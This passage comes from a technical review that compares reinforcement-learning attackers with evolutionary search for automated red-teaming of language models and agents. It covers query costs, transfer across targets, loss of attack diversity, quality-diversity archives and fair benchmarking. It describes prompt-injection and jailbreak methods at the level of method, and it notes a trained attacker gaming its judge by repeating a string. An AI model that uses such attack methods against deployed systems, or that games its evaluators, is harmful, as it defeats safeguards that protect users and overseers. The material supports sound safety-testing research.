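These figures don't account for how often each method succeeds. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injected instructions, PISmith found a working attack in nearly every case, while PAIR did so in roughly a fifth. PAIR therefore used about 225 queries per solved case, compared with 19 for PISmith, including its training. After about 70 cases, PISmith needs fewer queries per solved case than PAIR, even counting training. This comparison understates PISmith's advantage if PAIR couldn't solve the remaining cases with any number of queries.

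PISmith's advantage mostly disappears on an easy target. Against an undefended 4-billion-parameter model, the strategy search succeeded in 99 percent of cases and PISmith in practically all. The search would probably also have stopped sooner on this target, which would raise the break-even point.

A trained attacker can also use fewer queries than a search for reasons unrelated to training. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a small model to make a few edits to a text, and this model needed fewer queries than PAIR in all six comparisons. But the untrained version of the same model used about as few. Under one of two judges, training also had almost no effect on the attack's success against GPT-5.4-mini, whose accuracy was 84.0 percent after the trained model's attack and 84.4 percent after the untrained model's. The untrained attacker is therefore a necessary baseline for the number of queries as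 well as for success.

### Tokens, hardware and people

The tester can include other costs by using the same formula with money instead of queries. Suppose, with invented prices, that each query to the target costs 2 cents and that the search also pays a frontier model 3 cents to write each candidate. The search then costs $13 per task, while the trained attacker, which runs on the tester's own hardware, costs 20 cents. If training costs $78 in queries and $50 in computing, the attacker pays for itself after 10 tasks. If training also takes $1,200 of an engineer's time beyond what the search would need, the break-even point rises to 104 tasks.

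Updating the weights can be a small part of the cost of training an attacker. Chen and colleagues report that GRPO took about 1.5 hours to use up its 260 queries on one ordinary graphics card, while evolutionary search took 1.5 to 2 hours. Most of GRPO's time was spent waiting for the target to respond. Wen and colleagues, who trained a larger attacker on much more expensive hardware, also attribute most of the cost to the number of queries.

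A red-teaming system can need a lot of compute even when its learned component is tiny. The selector in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* has only about 2,200 parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. Running 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, or 25 to 43 seconds per trial. The language models must account for nearly all of that time.

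### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

The break-even formula assumes that a trained attacker works on tasks it has never seen. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing RL-Hammer, trained on banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, with stored attack strings. The strings were the endings from their transfer tests. Their own method had produced them in separate runs on five banking tasks, also against GPT-5-nano. The table gives the ASR per attempt on eight cases, two from each of AgentDojo's four domains.

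| Target | Stored strings | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 0.0% |

On GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer succeeded on both banking cases but on none of the six from other domains, so its skill seems to have been specific to banking. The strings did better on the other four models, although Chen and colleagues' table doesn't mark the difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash as significant. In the test with one fixed banking goal, the strings clearly led only on GPT-4o-mini, with 45 percent to RL-Hammer's 22.9 percent.

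Both sides of this experiment used GRPO, so it compares keeping a trained model with keeping the attacks that training produced. It doesn't compare reinforcement learning with evolution, which could produce saved attacks just as well.

The result is also weak evidence against reusable policies in general. RL-Hammer had only three runs and much less training than its designers gave it. The strings came from five source tasks that Chen and colleagues chose for their high success rates. A tester building a library could reasonably do the same, but this selection gives the strings an advantage that RL-Hammer didn't have.

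PISmith's results are much more encouraging. After training on 100 question-answering cases, its attacker also worked on 12 other benchmarks, including document summaries and code completion. Across all 13 benchmarks, a single attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 48 percent for RL-Hammer trained on the same cases. On one benchmark with long documents and strict rules for the answer's format, PISmith succeeded 61 percent of the time and RL-Hammer 1 percent. Although the user's tasks were new, the attacker's goals came throughout from the same four categories, such as adding an advertisement or faking a server error.

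Broader training also helped. PISmith's attacker scored 38 percent against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo when trained only on office tasks. Adding software-development tasks from another benchmark raised this to 75 percent, well above the 53 percent that PIMiner, the untrained system with a written memory, achieved on a different sample of cases. RL-Hammer's failure outside banking may therefore be largely due to narrow training data.

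Skill can carry over partly because the attacker may learn something very simple. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often settled on fixed sentences to put before and after any instruction. They point out that a tester could then discard the model and keep the sentences. In such cases the trained policy adds almost nothing to the sentences, which take less compute to use.

### Can one attacker pursue any goal?

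If an attacker were general-purpose, the same training would serve many more tasks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tests this idea by giving the attacker a written description of its goal. The goals come from garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. The researchers used some goals for training and held out others for testing, especially those that ordinary content filters rarely cover.

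A large language model expands each description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and grading instructions for the judge. This produced 36,220 training prompts. The 8-billion-parameter attacker earns a low reward for an unreadable answer, a slightly higher one for a properly formatted attack that fails, and a high one for an attack that succeeds. For goals not used in training, garak's detectors determine whether an attack worked. The attacker never trained against those detectors, so its gain on them can't come from learning their particular flaws.

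Training gave a modest gain on these goals. If the average success rates of 20.9 and 37.8 percent applied to every attempt, the first success would take 4.8 attempts on average without training and 2.6 with it. Even if training had used each of its prompts only once, it would take about 17,000 successes to save as many queries as training used. But these rates are averages, and goals differ widely. If the untrained model almost never succeeds at a particular goal, training could save thousands of queries on that goal alone.

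*Red-Bandit* trains its attacker without querying the target, so T is zero if it counts only queries to the target. It trains ten small add-ons to one attacker model, each for one style of attack, such as slang or role play. The training reward depends only on whether a safety classifier labels the attacker's prompt unsafe. The risk is that the target may not comply with a prompt that the classifier labels unsafe.

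The method first queries the target at test time, when a bandit algorithm chooses which style to use. The algorithm estimates each style's success rate from the attempts so far, adds a bonus for styles it has seldom tried, and picks the style with the highest total. Within ten attempts, this version succeeded on 93.3 percent of harmful requests to GPT-4o, compared with 82.4 percent for Atoxia, an attacker trained on a different model. With one attempt, Atoxia did better, at 48.2 percent to 29.8 percent, presumably because the bandit needed some attempts to learn about the target. The judge counted any response without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, so all these rates may be too high.

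A test on Llama 3.1 8B separates the two parts. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of successes on 104 requests, with one attempt per request.

| | Random choice of style | Bandit chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 40 | 53 |
| Trained attacker | 58 | 61 |

The bandit alone added 13 successes. Training the model as well added only eight more, a gain that could be due to chance. A tester could therefore get much of the benefit by using a bandit to choose among styles for an untrained model.

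### What happens when the target changes?

Developers release new models often, and an attacker trained on one model may not work on the next. Wen and colleagues tested this by training attackers on one model and using them on others. They also trained each attacker on Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per test case.

| Trained on | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
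|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

The attackers did very well on held-out cases for the model they had trained on, but nearly all of them failed on GPT-5. Even training on GPT-5-mini didn't help, although including GPT-5 itself in the training raised the attack success rate to 72 percent. Attackers do sometimes transfer between models in the same family. One trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 99 percent of cases on the 70-billion version.

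If a tester has to retrain the attacker for every release, the break-even number applies to each release separately. PISmith's attacker would then need 444 cases per release to use fewer queries than PAIR. Before retraining, the tester can try the old attacker on 30 new cases. If its success rate is still 10 percent, there is only a 4 percent chance that all 30 attempts will fail.

The same problem arises whenever a developer changes a model's defences. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) teaches agents to resist injected instructions and trains a separate RL-Hammer attacker for each target. In one case, after 20 passes of training, the attack on the original Llama 3.1 8B worked but the attack on the hardened version still failed.

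A developer who also trains the target has far more use for an attacker. PISmith describes how OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a population of defending models, so that each side kept adapting to the other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. An attacker that writes training data for a major model is used on so many tasks that the cost of building it matters much less, and continual training keeps it from becoming outdated.

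### Reusing the results of a search

An evolutionary search can also start from prompts that worked before, and a tester can try stored prompts before searching at all. If the search budget is b queries, trying k stored prompts uses k queries and saves up to b whenever one of them works. This is worthwhile if the stored prompts solve more than a fraction k/b of tasks. With a budget of 260 queries, a single stored prompt needs to work on only about 0.4 percent of tasks.

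One of Chen and colleagues' strings worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 7.4 percent. Trying it first would use one query per case and save up to 19 on each case it solves. Against GPT-5-nano it worked on only two cases, so trying it first would use more queries than it saved. The real savings would be smaller for both models, because a search stops early on easy cases, and those are probably the ones a stored string solves.

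*AutoDojo* starts its leaderboard with attacks from earlier methods, including RL-Hammer. A language model then has six attempts to write a better one, and the search must return an attack that differs from all the starting ones. The search also looks for a single text that works across many users' requests, so one search can serve many requests.

When every method had the same number of target runs, AutoDojo had the highest attack success rate against most defences on GPT-4o-mini. With no defence, it reached 52.4 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for the best earlier attack. With the PIGuard filter, the figures were 28.0 and 18.1 percent. This small budget puts RL-Hammer and PISmith at a disadvantage because they need long training. Both improved with their full published budgets, but AutoDojo still did best against eight defences. Its success may come partly from reusing what a trained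 attacker had already found and partly from using a much stronger language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results, like those from PIMiner's library, show higher success for a given budget, but not how many queries the stored material saved. To measure that, a tester would run the same evolutionary search with and without an archive from other tasks and count the queries each run needed to reach the same ASR. The resources used to build the archive would take the place of T.

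Learned policies can also be combined with stored material. The small selector in Adaptive Instruction Composition chooses from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from public sources. Help Net Security reports that its choices succeeded more than twice as often as random combinations on three models. A selector trained on one model also worked on another without further training, perhaps because the stored tactics are general and the selector only has to rank them.

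### Small jobs and uncertain ones

A tester who wants a single working attack has little reason to train a reusable attacker. In the illustration, one task takes 260 queries with a search and 3,910 with training. This reasoning doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' method starts GRPO afresh on every case, so it has no upfront training to spread over many cases, and the choice between it and evolution depends mainly on which succeeds more often.

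Sometimes training isn't possible. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider may detect large numbers of hostile queries and ban the account, which is a problem for outside testers but not for the developer. The most capable models are usually available only as a service, without access to their weights. A tester can still use one as a mutator, which may be worth more than training a much weaker model. Training can also use its whole budget and produce nothing, as Yin and colleagues found with GPT-5.6.

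If training is possible but the number of tasks is unknown, the tester can start with search and train only after using about as many queries as training would take. In the illustration, the tester searches on the first 15 tasks, which takes 3,900 queries, and trains before the 16th. In the worst case, the work ends after the 16th task. The total is then 7,810 queries, slightly less than twice the 4,060 needed when training from the start.

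## Which method finds more kinds of failure?

An attacker trained only to succeed usually repeats a few effective attacks. An evolutionary search tends to do the same unless it reserves places for different types of prompt, and there are remedies for trained attackers too. In the best available comparison, a group of trained attackers covered more types of attack than two evolutionary searches did, but they had a better starting point and perhaps a different query budget.

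### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker can write two types of attack, one that always works and one that works 90 percent of the time. A developer would want to know about both. But if success is the only reward, the second type earns less on average, so the best policy never uses it.

The KL penalty, which keeps many trained attackers close to their starting model, softens this effect. Training with the penalty maximises the average, over the attacks that the attacker writes, of

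r(x) − β × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

where r(x) is the expected reward for attack x, π(x) is the probability that the trained attacker writes it, π₀(x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, this quantity has to be equal for all attacks. If it were higher for one of them, making that attack more probable would raise the average. Solving for π(x) gives

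π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the starting model uses the two types equally often, the trained model favors the first by exp(0.1/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the second type still makes up 27 percent of attacks. With β = 0.005, they are about 5 × 10⁸ to 1, so the second type almost never appears.

Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, so the odds are a better guide to which way training pushes the policy than to where the policy ends up. GRPO strengthens this push because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For yes-or-no rewards that is never above 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between two types.

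Types with exactly equal success rates keep their starting ratio, whatever β is. If an attacker narrows among types that seem equal, one possible cause is chance, since a few lucky successes can make one type common, just as random drift fixes irrelevant bits. Another is that the types aren't quite equal. With β = 0.005, a difference of one percentage point in success rate, which few testers could detect, gives odds of 7.4 to 1.

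### How much variety does training remove?

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. In each run, Tava used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker, with success as the only reward. After every two attacker updates, Tava also trained the target to refuse attacks that had just worked.

The measure, attack diversity retention, compares the trained attacker with the untrained one. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it didn't train on. An embedding model turns each attack into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. If d(b) is the average distance between attacks written for request b, then

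retention = sum of d(b) after training / sum of d(b) before training

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone.

After 24 attacker updates, retention had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from almost nothing to 85, 58 and 77 percent. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before they became less varied, with retention peaking at 1.41 and 1.66.

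Less varied attacks don't necessarily expose fewer failures. The trained attackers had fewer ways to attack each request, but at least one of the eight attacks worked for all 26 requests, compared with only four to six requests before training.

Some of the measured loss comes from attack length, because longer attacks were closer together even before training, and training made the attacks longer. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so most of the loss remained.

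The mix of strategies also changed. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical cases accounted for 14 percent of successes in the first three updates and 63 percent in the last three. However, one run lost as much diversity as the others even though its successes were still spread over four strategies at the end.

To look for the cause, Tava (2026) compared three training designs in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. This study used one random seed, whereas the first had repeated a single design with three. One attacker trained against a learning target, as before, another against a frozen target, and a third against a learning target with the attacker's learning rate halved. All success rates below are per attempt against the original target.

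| | Learning target | Frozen target | Learning target, half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| ASR after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| ASR after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen target, but by the end there was no clear difference between the first two versions. A plausible explanation for the delay against a learning target is that the target starts to refuse the attacks the attacker uses most, which makes other attacks relatively more rewarding. Tava's records offer little support for this explanation. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to work than other attacks, and this advantage was about the same just after the target was updated as at other times.

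The delay could also be partly luck, because each version was run only once. The first two versions were identical until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. In the three runs of the first study, retention after 12 updates was between 0.70 and 0.76, well below the 0.89 in the table.

There is better evidence that the narrowing starts with the reward. In all 72 updates of the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so training on success favoured a narrower set from the beginning. Against the learning target in the second study, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16 percent of attacks in updates 7 to 11 and in at least 83 percent in the last four updates. In updates 19 to 24, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 percent of the time, while the others succeeded 52 percent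 of the time. The worked example has the same ten-point gap, and Tava used a β of 0.005. Training may have created part of the gap, though, because the attacker had much more practice with that opening.

With the learning rate halved, nearly all the updates were small, but the attacker still lost almost 30 percent of its diversity. Large, unstable updates therefore don't seem to be the main cause of the loss.

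### Rewarding variety directly

If the reward causes the narrowing, the obvious remedy is to change it, an idea that comes from evolutionary computation. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects candidates by how much their behaviour differs from anything found before. This can help when small improvements lead to a dead end. Later methods combined novelty with a score for quality.

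In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a reward to attacker training for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe two common measures of this difference, one based on shared word sequences and the other on distance between embeddings. They also write that this kind of training lowers the attack success rate.

A small diversity bonus can keep several types of attack in use, but a large one can favor attacks that don't work. As a simplified example, suppose that two types of attack earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, plus a bonus of 0.2 times the share of attempts that belong to other types, and that there is no KL penalty. Training settles when both types earn the same total reward. This happens when the first type makes up 75 percent of attempts, because it then earns 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.05 and the second earns 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.75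 = 1.05. But if the bonus were weighted by 10 instead of 0.2, an attack that never worked could earn almost 10 for being unusual. With enough different useless attacks available, they would make up 81 percent of attempts.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to get variety in two stages. They first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. A harmless example of a goal is to make the target urge its user to exercise daily, and the question is whether the response does so. They then trained the attacker on all the goals. The attacker can't replace a difficult goal with an easy one, because the judge scores each response using the question for the assigned goal.

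The attacker can still use the same trick for every goal, and Beutel and colleagues found that it often learned only a small set of tactics. Tava's attackers also produced increasingly similar attacks for different requests during training. In the second stage, Beutel and colleagues therefore let the attacker write several attacks in a row. It sees its earlier attempts and earns a reward for succeeding in a new way. The reward measures difference mainly in style and tactics, so changing the subject is not enough. They report that the resulting attacks were considerably more diverse than those of earlier general methods and still highly effective.

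Another option is to change the training objective by using a GFlowNet, as Lee and colleagues did for red teaming. A GFlowNet learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which gives odds of only 1.1 to 1 in the example with two types. However, the result depends on how the tester defines the reward. If the reward is exp(r/β) multiplied by the starting model's probability, the target distribution is exactly the same as in training with a KL penalty, and a small β narrows it just as much. GFlowNets can also learn from stored attacks, so a type that the attacker has stopped writing can still influence its training.

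### How does an archive preserve variety?

Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of every type instead of one best candidate overall. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The tester first chooses features that divide candidates into types, such as the topic and style of a prompt, and makes a grid with one cell for each combination. The program puts some starting candidates in the grid, then repeatedly picks one from the grid, makes a variant, scores it and finds its cell. If that cell is empty or contains a candidate with a lower score, the variant goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.

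The earlier search for difficult questions about dates kept a pool of four, all about England or Russia. If the program had instead used a grid with one cell per country, it would have kept the Newton question for England and the Peter the Great question for Russia. It would also have kept the questions about the Eiffel Tower and the Berlin Wall, despite their low scores, because no question about France or Germany scored higher. It would have dropped the question about Charles I, which scored 0.6, because the Newton question scored 0.8.

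A mutator might later turn the Eiffel Tower question into one about the French Revolutionary calendar, in which Napoleon seized power in year 8. It would be much less likely to produce this question from the ordinary pool after everything about France had been deleted.

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attack prompts. Its grid combines risk categories with attack styles, and a language model compares each new prompt with the one already in the cell to decide which to keep. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each prompt will cause an unsafe response, and keeps every prompt with a probability above 60 percent.

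Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus ended with 10,418 prompts on average and Rainbow Teaming with 100. Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell, so the difference in counts doesn't show how many more kinds of failure RainbowPlus found. When Dang and colleagues also limited RainbowPlus to one prompt per cell, the two methods' prompts were equally varied in wording on this target, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. RainbowPlus also generated 20 variants in each of its 1,000 rounds, so it may have had many more chances to succeed.

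The difference in success was much clearer. Against Gemma 2 9B, with one of six sets of starting prompts, Rainbow Teaming had an ASR per attempt of 2.8 percent, while RainbowPlus had 89.0 percent, counting only its highest-scoring prompt in each cell. An archive can therefore be full of different prompts but contain very few failures.

*T-MAP* (2026) adapts the method to agents. Its grid has eight risk categories and eight attack styles, and an attack counts as realised only if the agent completes the harmful action with its tools. Before the mutator writes a variant for a cell, a language model analyses why the parent prompt succeeded and why the cell's current prompt failed. The program also records which tool calls tend to work after a given call.

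The researchers compared T-MAP with three simpler methods in five environments, such as an email account and a web browser, using 300 prompts per method in each environment. The table shows the average share of the 64 cells with a realised attack, and the average number of different tool sequences that led to one.

| Method | Cells with a realised attack | Different tool sequences |
|---|---|---|
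| Repeated sampling | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary evolution across cells | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 |

T-MAP found the most by either measure. But as the researchers point out, filling a cell doesn't always mean finding a new kind of failure, because a search could present the same sequence of actions in many styles. T-MAP filled about 37 cells (57.8 percent), and these shared at most 22 tool sequences. Repeated sampling filled only about six cells, with nearly as many different sequences. Evolution across cells copies what worked elsewhere, which helps fill the grid quickly but produces more repetition. Some repetition is also inevitable as successes accumulate, because there are only so many ways to misuse an email account.

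### Evolution narrows too

Without an archive or something similar, selection has much the same effect as reward. AutoDAN weights parents by e raised to their score. In a very large pool where children are always the same type as their parents, each generation therefore multiplies the odds between the two types in the first example by e^0.1. The odds are 2.7 to 1 after 10 generations and about 5 × 10⁸ to 1 after 200, the same odds a trained attacker reaches with a β of 0.1 and 0.005, respectively. In a pool of ordinary size, the second type would disappear long before generation 200, although mutation might bring it back.

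Speciation can resist this without a grid. The program groups similar prompts into species and usually chooses parents from within a species, so a successful family of prompts can displace all the others less easily. NEAT, the method that evolved controllers for keepaway, groups its networks this way.

Shelar and Desell tested whether speciation also preserves variety among attack prompts. They measured similarity either by embeddings or by whether a language model judged that two prompts implied each other. They formed species either around the best prompt in each group or by linking neighbours into chains. Combining these choices gave four versions, and a fifth had no species. They ran each version ten times with the same budget. The table gives the median number of species and the median across runs of the average score of the 50 best prompts.

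| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Score of best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Around the best prompt | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Around the best prompt | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| – | No species | – | 0.60 |

The best 50 prompts became less diverse during the search in every version. More species didn't reliably prevent this, and the version with only two species tied for the highest score. The results varied a lot from run to run, so the scores aren't enough to rank the versions.

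Chains can also join prompts that have little in common, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one species. In a test on 3,139 stored prompts, chaining with the implication measure put about 81 percent of the prompts it grouped into a species dominated by another topic. Chaining with embeddings did this to under 2 percent.

Shelar and Desell also looked at the topics of the highest-scoring prompts. With embeddings and chains, the best prompts of 21 species scored above 0.9 and covered 20 topics. With implication and chains, 70 prompts outside any species scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt. A tester who counted only successful prompts would have preferred the second search despite its narrower coverage.

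### Different failures or different wordings?

An archive preserves only the differences that its designer thought of. In the grid of countries, a question about the English calendar and one about leap years in England would fall in the same cell, so the program would delete one of them even if they exposed unrelated errors. It would also keep both a French and a German question that exposed the same error.

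Fixed labels can also keep researchers from noticing a new kind of attack. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, a language model must assign every attack to one of 11 styles. The program would file an attack in a twelfth style under one of the existing labels, where it might lose to a familiar attack with a higher score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of styles could change the results, and they leave a systematic test to later work.

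A distance measure doesn't need categories, but it may measure the wrong thing. An embedding model may put the questions about Newton and Charles I fairly far apart because one concerns a physicist and the other a king, even though the target gets both wrong because of the old English calendar. Replacing "English" with "Russian" in a question changes one word but can test a different calendar. Shelar and Desell make the same point about attacks, noting that prompts can look alike while asking for contradictory things, or do the same job despite looking different.

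Measures of variety can also disagree about the same attacks. In Tava's second study, the average distance between embeddings fell by about half against the learning target. The share of three-word sequences two attacks had in common hardly changed, because attacks for the same request shared very few even before training. A tester using only the second measure would have concluded that the attacks were as varied as before. In the *T-MAP* experiments, ordinary evolution produced prompts with more similar wording than repeated sampling did, but the average embedding similarity was the same for both methods.

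When the target is an agent, it seems better to count the different things it did, as *T-MAP* does with tool sequences. Even this can draw distinctions that are too fine, since getting the agent to read the same two files in a different order doesn't reveal a new weakness. A developer could instead group failures by what fixes them. If training the target to resist one attack also stops another, the two probably share a cause, however different they look. This takes much more work than computing a distance, but it is closer to what the developer needs to know.

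### Has anyone compared coverage at equal budgets?

Wang and colleagues come closest with QDRT, which gives a learned policy the kind of grid that MAP-Elites uses. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. QDRT divides the styles among four attackers. Every 400 training steps, it reassigns the styles, giving each one as far as possible to an attacker that already produces it often.

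QDRT gives an attacker a target cell. The reward is the product of the probabilities that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the right category, and that the attack has the right style, so a successful attack of the wrong type earns little. QDRT also stores earlier attacks by cell and reuses them in training, which keeps rare types in the training data.

The table gives coverage, the share of cells with at least one prompt. Ruby Teaming is a version of Rainbow Teaming that adds a memory of successful attacks. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method, used here with a KL penalty but no reward for diversity.

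| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| Attacker trained on examples only | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same, told which cell to aim for | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

QDRT covered almost the whole grid on all three targets. REINFORCE covered less than the attacker trained only on examples, which fits Tava's finding that rewarding only success makes an attacker's prompts less varied. Telling an attacker which cell to aim for also helped a great deal. Even without reinforcement learning, the attacker given this instruction covered more cells than either evolutionary search, though it led Ruby Teaming by only one point on Gemma.

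Coverage includes cells whose best attack is weak. Wang and colleagues also add up the judge's scores over the grid, so the average score per filled cell can be estimated. On Llama, this average was about 0.52 for Rainbow Teaming, 0.69 for QDRT and 0.72 for REINFORCE. REINFORCE therefore found slightly better attacks than QDRT on average, but it filled only about 89 cells, compared with QDRT's 148.

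The comparison among REINFORCE, GFlowNets and QDRT is reasonably fair, because all three had the same number of evaluations and training steps. However, QDRT had the advantage of training for the same categories that determined its final score. Part of this advantage could come from learning the style judge's biases. When a different language model relabelled the styles, QDRT's total score on Llama fell from 102 to 96 but stayed well above the other two methods' scores, so those biases probably explain little of its lead.

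The comparison with evolutionary search is much weaker. Wang and colleagues used the same grid, targets and judges for Rainbow and Ruby Teaming, but they don't clearly state that these searches had the same number of queries. The starting points also differed. The evolutionary searches began with public attack prompts that covered 11 to 13 percent of the grid, while the trained attackers learned from a version of this data that PAIR had already improved, which covered 32 to 37 percent. That improvement required queries too, and an evolutionary search could have started from the same improved data.

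The trained attackers were also handicapped because they were all based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The developers of RLbreaker had failed to train GPT-2 to write attacks at all. The model's success here suggests that good starting examples can matter more than the attacker's size.

The other studies can't settle the question either. *T-MAP* and Shelar and Desell gave every method the same budget but compared only untrained searches. Tava's studies included no evolutionary search. The evidence does show that plain reward training is a poor choice for a tester who wants variety, and that a trained attacker can cover a grid very well if it is rewarded for doing so. It doesn't show whether a good archive search would have covered as much with the same number of queries and the same starting prompts.

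Testers may be able to combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues suggest using prompts from Rainbow or Ruby Teaming as starting data for QDRT, or adding them to its stored attacks. Evolutionary search would then supply the first examples of rare types of attack, and QDRT would use them to train attackers that can write many more.

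## How should the two be compared fairly?

A fair comparison gives a learned policy and an evolutionary search the same total budget, language model, feedback and starting prompts. It scores both on cases held out from tuning, using a judge with a measured error rate. The matched comparison by Chen and colleagues came closest to this, but they tuned GRPO more than the evolutionary search.

### Counting the costs

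Many studies report only the number of queries to the target. A full budget also includes calls to the judge and any critic, the tokens that the attacker or mutator reads and writes, the computing time for training, and all the trial runs used to choose settings. The two families use different amounts of each, so omitting an item can favour one of them. For example, if an evolutionary search uses a frontier model as its mutator, counting only queries to the target leaves out all of that model's computation.

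Queries used for tuning are the easiest to overlook. Chen and colleagues tried four mutation rates for random mutation on 144 banking cases. At up to 260 queries per case, this could take 149,760 queries for each target, four times as many as the final test on those cases. The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of queries for tuning. A method with many sensitive settings will then do worse, as it would for a tester with limited time.

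Researchers should also plot results against the query budget, because the better method may change between 50 and 500 queries. If they record how many queries each case took to reach its first success, they can plot the share of cases solved within any given number of queries. For a reusable attacker, the curve should start at the number of training queries per case. With 15,000 training queries and 500 cases, it would start at 30 queries.

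The median number of queries is a poor substitute for this curve. Nasr and colleagues report medians that leave out every case in which the search failed. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 percent of cases with no defence and 69 percent with Prompt Sandwiching, yet the median fell from 58 queries to 38, which makes the defended model look easier to attack. The median may have fallen partly because some slow successes became failures and were left out.

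Both methods also need the same stopping rule. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO program, a run ends early only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and finishes the user's task. A search that stopped at its first successful attack would seem to need fewer queries, even if both methods found that attack after the same number of queries.

### Matching the models and choosing baselines

The same language model should write the attacks for both methods, and both should receive the same feedback and starting prompts. Otherwise one method may do better because of something the other could also have used. Because a weak model may handicap evolution more than GRPO, researchers should run the comparison with both a weak model and a strong one. The strong model needs open weights so that GRPO can train it.

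A tester who only wants to choose a tool could instead compare the best version of each method at the same price, such as a small trained attacker against a search that uses a frontier model to mutate prompts. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether training caused the difference.

Every comparison should include best-of-n sampling, to measure what the language model can do without search, and random mutation, to measure what selection can do without a language model.

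The baselines need tuning as well. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each harmful request, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). But the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. For example, suppose two of ten requests always succeed and the others never do. The average success rate is 20 percent, and 49 attempts succeed on only two requests. If all ten requests instead succeed 20 percent of the time, the average is the same, but 49 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed on all ten. Running best-of-n sampling at a low temperature may therefore make any other method look good by comparison.

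### How judge errors distort the results

A method that searches hard for high scores will also find the judge's mistakes. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained, for example, found one by repeating a string. They recommend looking at what the attacker does instead of relying on one automatic score, and they checked all their attacks by hand. Even a program that checks an agent's actions can be wrong. AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed in their contest for human attackers, and people had to settle the appeals.

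Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected effect of judge errors as

recorded ASR = s × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

where s is the share of real failures that the judge detects and f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as failures. The table uses s = 90 percent and f = 2 percent.

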